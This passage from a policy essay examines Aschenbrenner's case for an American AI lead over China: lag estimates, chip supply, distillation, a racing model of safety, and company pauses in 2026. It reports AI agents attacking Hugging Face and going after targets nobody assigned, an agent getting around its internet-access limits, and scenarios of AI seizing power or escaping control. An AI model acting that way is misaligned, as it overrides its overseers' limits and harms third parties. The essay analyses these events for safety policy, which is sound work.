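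*The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, a 2026 essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, takes the opposite view from Aschenbrenner on how to compete with China. It argues that the United States can beat China at the frontier but never at centralisation, because an authoritarian state can concentrate power without consequences at home. It says the United States should instead keep many independent centres of AI development, a strategy the Chinese Communist Party could not copy without losing control. This would preserve rivals to any would-be dictator, but it would also give up the single command that Aschenbrenner thinks is necessary for slowing down at a dangerous moment.

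### The checks that existed in late 2026

In late 2026 the United States had neither a government project nor binding federal controls on AI companies. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary, one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Trump described the approach as corporate "self-policing".

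The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, appoint an internal team to check the monitoring, bring in an independent evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the other three steps. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government does not appoint the evaluator or set a common method of testing. According to the accord's text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law later.

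These controls could catch a model that hacks into other systems or helps someone make a chemical weapon, but they do much less about concentrated power. The evaluators will check whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company itself decides what the controls are intended to do. An AI that faithfully helped its chief executive seize power could therefore pass. The board committee is the only layer that might stop the chief executive, if its members are independent and learn about the plan in time.

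Two weeks before the signing, Trump had rejected calls for stronger rules, writing that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (The New Republic, *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails*). He added that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies (The New Daily, *Trump*, 2026). Vice-President Vance suspected that the companies' request for regulation was a "Trojan horse". His suspicion is reasonable, since large companies can use rules to hold back smaller ones, but it doesn't justify relying on one man's judgement instead. In *All Hail the Superior Intelligence?*, Cash (2026) asks why Trump seems to believe that he alone should govern AI.

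Trump's social media post is poor evidence for Aschenbrenner's reply. Aschenbrenner trusts the government because institutions restrain whoever holds office, and he says that the project will be necessary "regardless of the Administration". But his chain of command would end with the president, and in September 2026 Trump's stated view was that he himself was the necessary restraint. Trump was arguing against regulation, not announcing a seizure of power, and his post left the powers of Congress and the courts intact.

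### Comparing an American win with a Chinese one

Aschenbrenner's standard of error correction can be used to compare the two possible winners. A society can still correct its mistakes only if people keep control of the AI and no small group uses that control to make its own rule permanent. If superintelligence lets the winner decide what happens everywhere, the chance of such a society after each country's win is the chance that people keep control multiplied by the chance that nobody then locks in power. The last row of the table below averages the two results, weighted by each country's chance of winning. The other figures are invented, because nobody has reliable estimates, but they show what the choice depends on.

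| | Slower course | Race that does mild harm | Race that does severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reaches superintelligence first | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| People keep control of the AI | 80% | 70% | 30% |
| Lock-in after an American win | 20% | 30% | 60% |
| Lock-in after a Chinese win | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| A society that can still correct itself | 36% | 45% | 11% |

Katzke and Futerman's objection lowers the value of an American win, but that win is still better than a Chinese one in all three columns. If racing makes lock-in and loss of control only slightly more likely, the greater chance of an American win justifies it. If racing weakens American checks on power and rushes safety work, the slower course is better even though China then wins half the time. The advantage of an American win over a Chinese one also shrinks as loss of control becomes more likely, because it hardly matters which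 country built an AI that nobody can control.

If nuclear deterrence holds, the loser could keep its own political system, and less would depend on who finishes first. But a coup would still be a danger inside each country, since a president is very unlikely to use nuclear weapons against his own capital.

A reader's comment on *AI-enabled coups* argues that a person who seizes power with AI has to trust it to do the job and can't easily use other people to supervise it. If the system had aims of its own, it could then seize power for itself. Stronger checks on the people in charge of an American project would therefore also reduce the chance that humans lose control to AI.

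## How close China is, against what the essay predicted

Aschenbrenner wants the democracies to be about two years ahead when superintelligence arrives. In late 2026 most estimates put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones. China has come this close without building more computing power than the United States, which he expected to be half of China's strategy.

### The forecast in 2024

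In Situational Awareness, published in June 2024, Aschenbrenner thought that Chinese labs were at best level with the second tier of American labs. He pointed out that Yi-Large, a Chinese model, had reached GPT-4's level more than a year after OpenAI released GPT-4. Another Chinese model, Yi-34B, had almost the same design as Llama 2, from the American company Meta. But he warned against dismissing China, because OpenAI had seemed far ahead of Google in late 2022, and a year and a half later Google was a serious competitor because it had started trying.

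He expected China to do the same once its government took AGI seriously. China could already make chips on a 7-nanometre process, the same generation used for Nvidia's A100, and he thought that was good enough. He estimated the extra cost from market prices. Huawei's Ascend 910B cost about $17,000 and performed about as well as an A100, while Nvidia's newer H100 cost $20,000 to $25,000 and performed about three times as well. On those figures, China was paying a little over twice as much for the same computing power, and he put the ratio at two to three times.

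He did not think this would stop China. By his figures, manufacturing makes up less than a fifth of the price of an Nvidia chip, and chips make up 50 to 60 per cent of the cost of a data centre, so tripling the manufacturing cost would raise the data centre's cost by at most about a quarter. He was less sure how many chips China could produce, but he saw a very reasonable chance of large-scale production within a few years.

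The essay predicted that the largest AI projects would run short of electricity before chips. It estimated that a trillion-dollar computing cluster would need about 100 gigawatts. It argued that China could outbuild the United States because China had added roughly as much generating capacity in ten years as the United States has in total, while American capacity had barely grown.

Aschenbrenner saw algorithms as the main American advantage. He expected that within a few years, Western labs' better methods would be worth as much as a cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. He also expected Chinese spies to steal those methods, or the finished models, unless the labs greatly improved their security.

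Situational Awareness puts growth in effective compute at about tenfold a year. At that pace, a tenfold advantage is a lead of about one year, and a hundredfold advantage is a lead of about two. The essay's best guess is slightly faster, at five tenfold gains in four years, which shortens these leads to about 10 and 19 months.

Aschenbrenner's two-year lead depended on an algorithmic advantage at the top of his range and on China not making up time with hardware. If China had built three times as much computing power as the United States, it would have recovered about six months.

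### DeepSeek R1

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a little-known Chinese company, released R1, a reasoning model that worked through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had introduced models of this kind only four months earlier. According to 80,000 Hours, DeepSeek claimed to have spent $6 million on training, while American companies were spending tens of millions. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day.

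The $6 million figure made R1 look more surprising than it was. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, has found that two other Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs. The final training run can therefore be a small part of the cost of developing a model.

R1's efficiency was also roughly in line with Aschenbrenner's forecast. R1 beat GPT-4 with about a fifth as much training computation, by Epoch AI's estimate. On Aschenbrenner's trend, better algorithms should have cut the computation needed for a given level of performance about eightfold in the 22 months between the two releases.

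The timing was harder to reconcile with his view that American labs would keep a long lead unless someone stole their secrets. DeepSeek had nearly matched a new American method within months. R1 scored 139 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score. OpenAI's o1-mini, from September 2024, scored 137, and its full o1 model, from December, scored 143, though the margins of error overlap. DeepSeek also released R1 as an open-weight model, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware could run it.

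### The gap since R1

The security company Recorded Future (2025) estimated the gap a few months after R1 came out. The UK's AI Security Institute, the US government's standards agency NIST, and Epoch have since made their own estimates. NDTV reported the AI Security Institute's estimate, and Inc. Russia reported NIST's.

| Estimate | Period | Models compared with the US frontier | Months behind |
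|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded Future | May 2025 | Chinese generative models | 3 to 6 |
| Epoch AI | 2023 to late 2025 | Best Chinese models | 7 on average |
| NIST, in Inc. Russia | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Best open-weight models from any country | 4 on average |
| AI Security Institute, in NDTV | Mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 |
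| 80,000 Hours | Late 2026 | Best Chinese models | 6.5 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro is about eight months behind on NIST's assessment and four to seven months behind on the UK AI Security Institute's, so the choice of tests matters. The institute found that the gap had narrowed from between six and ten months for most of 2025. In Epoch's longer record, the gap has swung between four and 14 months, so a change of two months either way may not last.

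Epoch's four-month figure needs the most qualification because it covers open-weight models from any country, including American ones such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and leaves out Chinese models whose developers keep the parameters private. But by the spring of 2026, a Chinese company led in open-weight models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April, about 11 points above gpt-oss-120b. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score in November 2025, which puts Kimi K2.6 about five months behind.

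Epoch also gives the open-weight gap as 8 points on its index, which is about seven months of progress at the frontier's recent rate of about 14 points a year. Epoch compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. An earlier Epoch estimate, of three months and 7 points, has the same discrepancy. Scores jump when companies release new models, so the two measures need not agree, but four months is probably a low estimate.

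Some recent reports suggest that the gap has almost disappeared. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* describes a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis made after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September 2026. The model scored 81.1 on LiveBench, a set of AI tests, against 83.4 for Anthropic's model, a gap of about 3 per cent. Bloomberg had put the gap at 15 per cent earlier in the year and 9 per cent in May. According to State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, Stanford's 2026 AI Index also describes the gap as effectively closed.

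But a gap in percentages can't be read as a gap in time. On a test easy enough for all the leading models to do well, their scores will be close no matter how long the weaker ones took to reach that level. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, 28 per cent below the 65 scored by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Ahmed also reports that the lag could grow to nine months because of American export controls, problems with China's own chips, and a crackdown on copying from American models.

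### What the lag figures leave out

Epoch dates models by their public release. American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. An estimate in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the American lead for this reason, which would make it about nine months. The lead in internal models matters for Aschenbrenner's argument because an intelligence explosion would start with models a lab was using internally.

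The figures also measure how long ago American models had the abilities Chinese models have now, which can differ from the time China will need to reach the present American level. scaling01 draws this distinction in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The two times are equal only if both sides progress at the same speed. If China were six months behind but advanced half as fast, it would take a year to reach the present American level.

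China could well advance more slowly, because it has much less computing power. ChinaTalk estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much as the Chinese labs, even counting the chips that Chinese labs rent abroad.

A test score measures what one copy of a model can do, but economic and military power also depend on how many copies can run. The number matters most in an intelligence explosion. If an American lab could run Aschenbrenner's 100 million automated researchers, a Chinese lab with an equally good model and a sixteenth of the computing power could run about 6 million. The Chinese lab would also have a sixteenth as much computing power for experiments, which he considers the main bottleneck.

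Having 16 times fewer researchers would slow Chinese research by a factor of about 1.6, rather than 16, if the relationship behind Aschenbrenner's estimate, a tenfold speed-up from a millionfold effort, holds at smaller scales. The shortage of computing power for experiments would probably slow it more. China might recover some of the lost time by taking less care over safety, which Aschenbrenner worries could let it outrun the United States. But the gap in computing power is a serious problem for his scenario of China stealing an automated researcher and racing ahead, since a stolen model would still need computers to run on.

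Chinese companies also have less money to spend on closing the gap. According to 80,000 Hours, the six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million monthly users, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many weekly users.

### Chips, electricity and export controls

Aschenbrenner was right that China could make useful AI chips on a 7-nanometre process, but he overestimated how quickly it could make enough of them. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei aims to produce about 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips this year. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes them on a 7-nanometre-class process without extreme ultraviolet lithography, which Western firms use for their most advanced chips and China cannot buy. SMIC gets far fewer working chips from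 each silicon wafer than its Taiwanese competitor TSMC, and demand exceeds supply.

Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026. Aschenbrenner thought China might have ample chips for clusters costing $100 billion or more within a few years. By his estimates, a $100 billion cluster would contain $50 billion to $60 billion worth of chips, so Huawei's expected sales for 2026 would cover between a fifth and a quarter of the chips for one cluster.

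The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that China would not make its own chips fast enough to matter by 2027. It noted that Huawei's best chips depended on wafers from Taiwan's TSMC, which tighter sanctions would cut off. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC now makes Huawei's main Ascend chip, so China depends less on Taiwan. The prediction about quantity still looks reasonable.

Huawei's position is improving. SMIC aims to increase its output on 7-nanometre and 5-nanometre processes fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month. Huawei says its next chip, the Ascend 960, will be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule and with twice the performance, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). These are the companies' own targets, and they may miss them.

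DeepSeek has already optimised its V4 model, released in April 2026, for Huawei's hardware and runs its own service on Ascend chips, according to Tom's Hardware. But Huawei's 950PR chip is better at running finished models than at training new ones. Huawei planned a chip for training, the 950DT, for the end of the year.

China's advantage in electricity helps it use weaker chips. Huawei connects large numbers of them into "super-nodes", which it says can match systems built on advanced Nvidia chips. Weaker chips need more power for the same work, as Aschenbrenner noted in 2024, and China can supply it more easily than most countries. But more electricity cannot make up for a shortage of chips. According to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*, Huawei's Eric Xu concedes that its individual chips are weaker than Nvidia's best, and he plans no large exports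 because Chinese customers already want more than Huawei can make. For China, at least, chips have been a tighter limit than power, the reverse of what Aschenbrenner predicted for the largest clusters.

American export controls are one reason for the shortage, and Aschenbrenner called them "incredibly prescient". He expected Washington to become stricter as it took AGI more seriously. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) describes the opposite. In May 2025 the Trump administration scrapped the AI Diffusion Rule, which set worldwide limits on chip exports. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China if the US government took 25 per cent of the revenue. Under a rule of January 2026, officials review licence applications for such chips case by case instead of presuming they will refuse them.

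These changes gave China fewer chips than one might expect. By May 2026, customs disputes and American demands to monitor how buyers used the chips had held up H200 deliveries despite the licences, according to Finance.ua's *Huawei готовится к доминированию на рынке ИИ-чипов Китая в 2026 году*. Chinese officials were also advising companies to buy domestic chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of China's AI chip market had fallen to zero.

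Chinese labs still use American chips, some smuggled and others rented from foreign data centres. Ahmed reports that the United States is tightening the rules on renting. If it succeeds, the 16-fold gap in computing power could grow, at least until Huawei and SMIC can produce more chips.

### Theft, copying and invention

Dubach argues that Aschenbrenner correctly predicted that American advances would spread to China but was wrong about how. In Dubach's account, Chinese labs caught up by reading published papers, working out how American systems must function, and training their own on much smaller budgets, not by stealing models. If so, anyone who argues that theft is China's main route to the frontier underrates Chinese researchers and recommends the wrong defence.

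Kyle Chan gave evidence for this view in written testimony to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. He thinks copying from American models can improve a model only to a limited extent, and that Chinese labs have published genuine innovations that American researchers recognise. He notes that as many as half of the researchers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, have been Chinese. According to 80,000 Hours, more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and more of them now stay there to work.

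Aschenbrenner argued that Chinese labs already had the practical skill needed for large training runs. He thought they lacked a few important algorithmic ideas, each simple enough to explain in an hour-long call. R1 suggests that an outside lab can sometimes work out such an idea on its own.

But Chinese labs have also relied on American models through distillation, which is neither espionage nor independent invention. In distillation, a developer sends questions to one model and uses the answers to train another. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that companies often do this legitimately, for instance to make smaller versions of their own models. It becomes adversarial when the developer extracts a competitor's abilities without permission.

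Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, report that Anthropic found more than 16 million such exchanges with Claude, from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed them to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. ChinaTalk reports that MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of them and mainly targeted Claude's ability to write software on its own. Anthropic later attributed a further campaign, of 151 million exchanges, to Alibaba.

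Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has an interest in presenting their success as copying. The Jamestown Foundation found independent evidence in Chinese research papers, which openly describe an effort to distil the step-by-step reasoning of frontier models. Some of the papers explain how to avoid detection. Much of this work comes from researchers with ties to the Chinese military, the defence industry or the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

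The effect of distillation is much harder to establish. ChinaTalk relies on an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, which starts from the American labs' 16-fold advantage in computing power. Judging by how AI has improved with more computing power in the past, that should put them about 13 months ahead. Aschenbrenner's conversion gives 12 to 14 months. The institute estimates that distillation has let Chinese labs make up about six and a half of those 13 months, which would explain why the actual gap is only about half as long as expected.

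This estimate rests on little direct evidence, including some of DeepSeek's own distillation experiments. Part of the unexplained progress could come from Chinese labs using their chips more efficiently or having more chips than outsiders know about. Epoch's Anson Ho doubts the efficiency explanation, because labs with more computing power can run more experiments and should find more improvements. Epoch also doubts that learning from others' published results can make up for a tenfold disadvantage. Even a lab that understood a new method at once would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would keep improving in the meantime.

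tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capabilities into those that China developed with its own chips, talent and data, and those that it got from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and other means. The evidence supports a large contribution from both. Aschenbrenner was right that China would depend on American advances, and Dubach is right that it did not need to steal a finished model.

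Aschenbrenner wanted to lock down the labs, but a distiller only needs access to a product that the labs sell to the public. OpenAI and Anthropic now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect extraction. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic said, based on early evidence, that it had cut the data reaching distillers by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI says that its testers now recover hidden reasoning in less than 1 per cent of attempts, down from 54 per cent.

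The defences may work less well for writing software, the skill that would matter most in automating AI research. A customer who uses Claude to write code has to see the code and the steps Claude takes. A Chinese lab can collect those, run the code to find out what works, and train its own model on the results without seeing the hidden reasoning. Resellers in China also offer access to Claude through foreign computers, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data.

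### Whether a two-year lead was ever available

On public evidence, the United States has not had a two-year lead in AI models since 2023. The largest gap Epoch has measured is 14 months, which fits Aschenbrenner's remark that Yi-Large came more than a year after GPT-4. Even David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who used the race with China to argue for moving fast, claimed a lead of only six to nine months.

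Stricter policies in 2024 might have produced a longer lead, but probably not one of two years. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow closely behind American labs. Adding two months for unreleased models would bring the lead to about 16 months. By the Institute for Progress's conversion, American labs would need about 170 times as much computing power as Chinese labs to lead by two years, and would still have to prevent nearly all copying. The United States could perhaps have got closer to that by cutting off chip smuggling and China's chip rentals abroad early, at considerable cost to its own chip and cloud companies.

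Anthropic argues that democracies could still have a "commanding lead" by 2028 if governments tighten controls on chips and stop distillation, and that China will be close to the frontier if they do not. Anthropic would benefit commercially from both measures, but its argument is plausible because the US has much more computing power than China and the labs have only recently begun to defend themselves seriously against distillation.

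The lead could also grow once AI systems do most AI research, because American labs could run many more of them and give them more computing power for experiments. That is the most likely way for the United States to get a two-year lead, but it would happen during the intelligence explosion, and Aschenbrenner wants the country to have that lead before then. China could shorten the lead by mobilising the state behind a single AI project. His forecast that such an effort would make China a formidable competitor remains untested, since private companies with few chips and modest revenues have done most of China's AI work so far.

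## The lead as time to make superintelligence safe

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months might be enough to win a war. He wants a two-year lead largely because he expects the United States to need some of that time to make superintelligence safe.

Situational Awareness argues that the leader could "cash in" parts of its lead to make superintelligence safe. Nobody yet has a reliable way to control AI systems much smarter than people, and Aschenbrenner expects the worst problems to appear during the intelligence explosion, when the systems are changing fastest. The leader could pause for six months while researchers checked the latest system, or give much of its computing power to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend.

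The table below shows how much safety work different leads would allow. The last column gives the share of its computing power that the leader could divert to this work and still finish at the same time as its rival. It assumes that the leader has a year of work left, that its progress slows in proportion to the computing power it diverts, and that the rival keeps up its pace.

| Lead | Position after a six-month delay | Largest share of computing power for safety |
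|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 4 months behind | 14% |
| 6 months | Level | 33% |
| 9 months | 3 months ahead | 43% |
| 2 years | 18 months ahead | 67% |

A two-month lead would be too short for a six-month delay. The United States could spare about a seventh of its computers, but only if it knew exactly how far behind China was. Aschenbrenner thinks fear of losing would stop it from taking even that risk. A nine-month lead, the top of most estimates of China's lag in late 2026, would allow one six-month delay, with little of the lead left afterward.

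The six months is only his example, and he gives no estimate of how long the safety work would take. If it took three years, a two-year lead would not be enough. Time spent on safety also reduces the military advantage. A six-month delay would shrink the technology gap from about 18 years to 13 or 14, well short of the coalition's lead over Iraq.

Amodei has used the same numbers. After DeepSeek released R1, he told ChinaTalk that a country two years ahead could perhaps spend six months of that lead on safety, though he admitted that the plan might be futile. He said a country can stay ahead either by speeding up or by holding its rival back. Speeding up leaves less time to be careful, so he prefers export controls, which widen the lead without requiring the leading country to move faster.

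It also matters when the leader uses its lead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling dangerous systems. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. If he is right, a leader should save its lead for late in the race, as Aschenbrenner proposes.

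### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman that *AI & Society* published in 2016, presents a simple mathematical model of a race to build the first powerful AI. The model covers any number of teams, but two are enough to show how a lead affects safety.

Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

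Suppose that both teams know each other's capability, and that the leader is ahead by an amount Δ. The leader picks a safety level s, and the rival then compares two options:

- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI is safe with probability s, and a safe win by the leader is worth 1 − e to the rival, so the rival can expect s(1 − e).
- It can overtake. To do so it must cut its own safety level to just below s − Δ. A safe win is worth 1, so it can expect almost s − Δ.

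The rival will hold back if s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead is larger than the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and the highest enmity, e = 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.4, the safety level rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster drops to 50 per cent. The rival's expected payoff is then 0.3 whether it waits or overtakes, so it has no reason to cut its precautions further. With a lead of 0.6 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 40 per cent.

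The model therefore supports Aschenbrenner's wish for a larger lead, but until the leader reaches complete safety, halving the enmity does as much good as doubling the lead. Only the rival's enmity counts in the derivation, because the rival decides whether to overtake. Aschenbrenner's offer to leave China alone and share the benefits might reduce that enmity, but he would make it only once the United States was clearly going to win, by which time most of the dangerous racing would be over.

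The risk also depends on the number of teams. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and e = 1, the average chance of disaster rises from 67 per cent with two teams to 83 per cent with five, because the best two teams are usually closer together when there are more. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, which fits Aschenbrenner's proposal for a single American project.

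They also found, to their surprise, that information about capability makes the race more dangerous on average. It raises the risk when the lead is narrow, though it lowers the risk when the lead is wide. If neither of two teams knew anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster would be 50 per cent instead of 67. When a leader knows it is ahead by 0.6, the chance is 40 per cent.

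A lead of 0.2 in the model doesn't correspond to any number of months, and the percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes that a team can always increase safety by going more slowly. If nobody can find a way to control superintelligence, even a very long lead will not help.

### Why speed makes control harder

Katzke and Futerman argue that the speed that makes a lead decisive also makes superintelligence hardest to control. They claim that the danger must be greater if Aschenbrenner is right about military advantage than if he is wrong, but they do not estimate how likely people are to lose control.

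Losing control would have worse consequences because an AI able to defeat any army could also defeat the country that built it. Losing control would also be more likely. The system would have to outmatch other countries' AI as well as their armed forces to give a decisive advantage, and that probably requires a very sudden improvement. Methods that control one system may fail on a system many times more capable, and a sudden improvement would leave little time to invent new ones. A race would also draw researchers and computers away from work on control.

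A six-month pause uses six months of the lead however fast the intelligence explosion is, because the leader's AI stops improving while the researchers work. But the leader might need several pauses. The 100,000-fold gain in efficiency that Aschenbrenner expects in a year amounts to five tenfold gains. If researchers needed six months to develop new control methods after each one, the pauses would total 30 months, longer than the whole two-year lead. At two months each, the pauses would total ten months. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth.

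Aschenbrenner could answer that automated researchers would also speed up safety work. They probably would, but people would then have to rely on the systems they were trying to check.

Katzke and Futerman also doubt that the leader would have any time to spare. In their view, China would leave an American project alone only if it thought it could still win the race, and it would think so only if the race were close. A wide lead would therefore give China a reason to attack.

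Their objection is a strong reason to avoid what the physicist Max Tegmark calls a "suicide race", but a weaker reason to give up a lead once the race has started. If China were going to build superintelligence anyway, an American project would still be safer if it had time to stop.

### What the companies did in 2026

In the model, the leader uses its whole lead to improve safety because it gains nothing from winning by a wider margin. Real companies gain customers and investors by being further ahead, and in 2026 several had to choose between speed and caution.

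Anthropic once promised to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that promise with a weaker one that depends on its competitors. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy*, the company would consider a delay if it had a "significant lead", or if there were strong evidence that every company building highly capable AI was taking robust precautions. If competitors press on with weaker protections, it "will not necessarily delay".

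Anthropic's reasoning is the same as Aschenbrenner's, applied to a company instead of a country. It has some merit, because a careful company that falls behind loses influence over how others build AI. But it leaves Anthropic free to continue without adequate safeguards whenever the race is close, and Aschenbrenner thinks a close race is the most dangerous kind.

The pauses that summer followed accidents. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own, attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. Anthropic slowed some of its work after incidents of its own. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes like these were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable,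 verifiable pacing across the frontier". In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access.

These decisions are evidence that a company will stop for a few weeks after something alarming happens, but Aschenbrenner's plan requires the leader to stop for months, perhaps before anything has visibly gone wrong.

### Amodei's call to slow down

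In his September essay, Amodei argued that the whole industry should slow down, for two reasons. AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The Hugging Face attack also worried him, because the agents had gone after targets nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

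He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators access much like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments where the law prevented such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He did not want companies to stop training models.

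Amodei believes that an extra "year or two" of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. That is longer than the American lead over China, so the United States could not take that much time and stay ahead unless China slowed down too. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants to keep China from overtaking the United States by restricting its access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and by stopping theft and unauthorised distillation.

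Slowing down might use up less of the lead than it seems to. AI Futures' *How to pace the US frontier* argues that an American slowdown would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. If American labs paused for six months and Chinese progress fell to half its usual speed, the lead would shrink by only three months.

Chip controls could make China more hostile. The Global Times, a state-backed Chinese newspaper, called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for holding China back, according to The Standard's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*. In the racing model, if controls raised the American lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raised China's enmity from 0.4 to 0.6, the chance of disaster would stay at 50 per cent.

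Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the call to slow down came from Anthropic, the company that was winning. A limit on everyone's progress could help it stay in front. But the company in front also has the most room to slow down, so Amodei's position is consistent with both self-interest and sincere concern. What Anthropic gave up unilaterally is better evidence of his intentions.

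### What Anthropic gave up

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He wrote that no accident had prompted the delay and that he was willing to extend it.

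Six weeks is roughly 15 to 35 per cent of a lead of four to nine months over China. That is close to the share Aschenbrenner was prepared to spend on safety, which was a quarter of a two-year lead, or six months. But a smaller lead doesn't make a safety problem easier to solve, and six weeks is only about a quarter of the time he allowed.

Anthropic seems to have used the time for safety and security work. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Smaller research projects continued, so the delay probably set progress back by less than six weeks.

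Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic could see the original starting date or check the new one. The blog accepts that the company delayed something, because its share prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. But Anthropic kept launching products, including two new models ten days before its shares began trading.

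Anthropic made a larger sacrifice earlier in the year. Tech Trenches reports that it held back its Mythos model from February to June, and that Amodei thought it had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Four months is a serious delay for a business. But a company can still use a model it keeps from customers to develop the next one, so the delay would not necessarily slow an intelligence explosion.

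Anthropic's other new measure deals with that problem more directly. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable, but may use it for safety and security work. The company calls this an experiment. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days far too short. He imagines six more generations of Claude once AI can fully improve itself, so waiting 14 days for each would add at most 84 days. The legal version would total 12 to 18 months, which might be enough for useful work on control but could use up the entire lead over China if Chinese companies did not also wait.

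Amodei would accept only some of that risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows and that the United States has other ways to restrain China. If so, the United States has more time for safety work than its companies are using.

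### Who can spend a national lead

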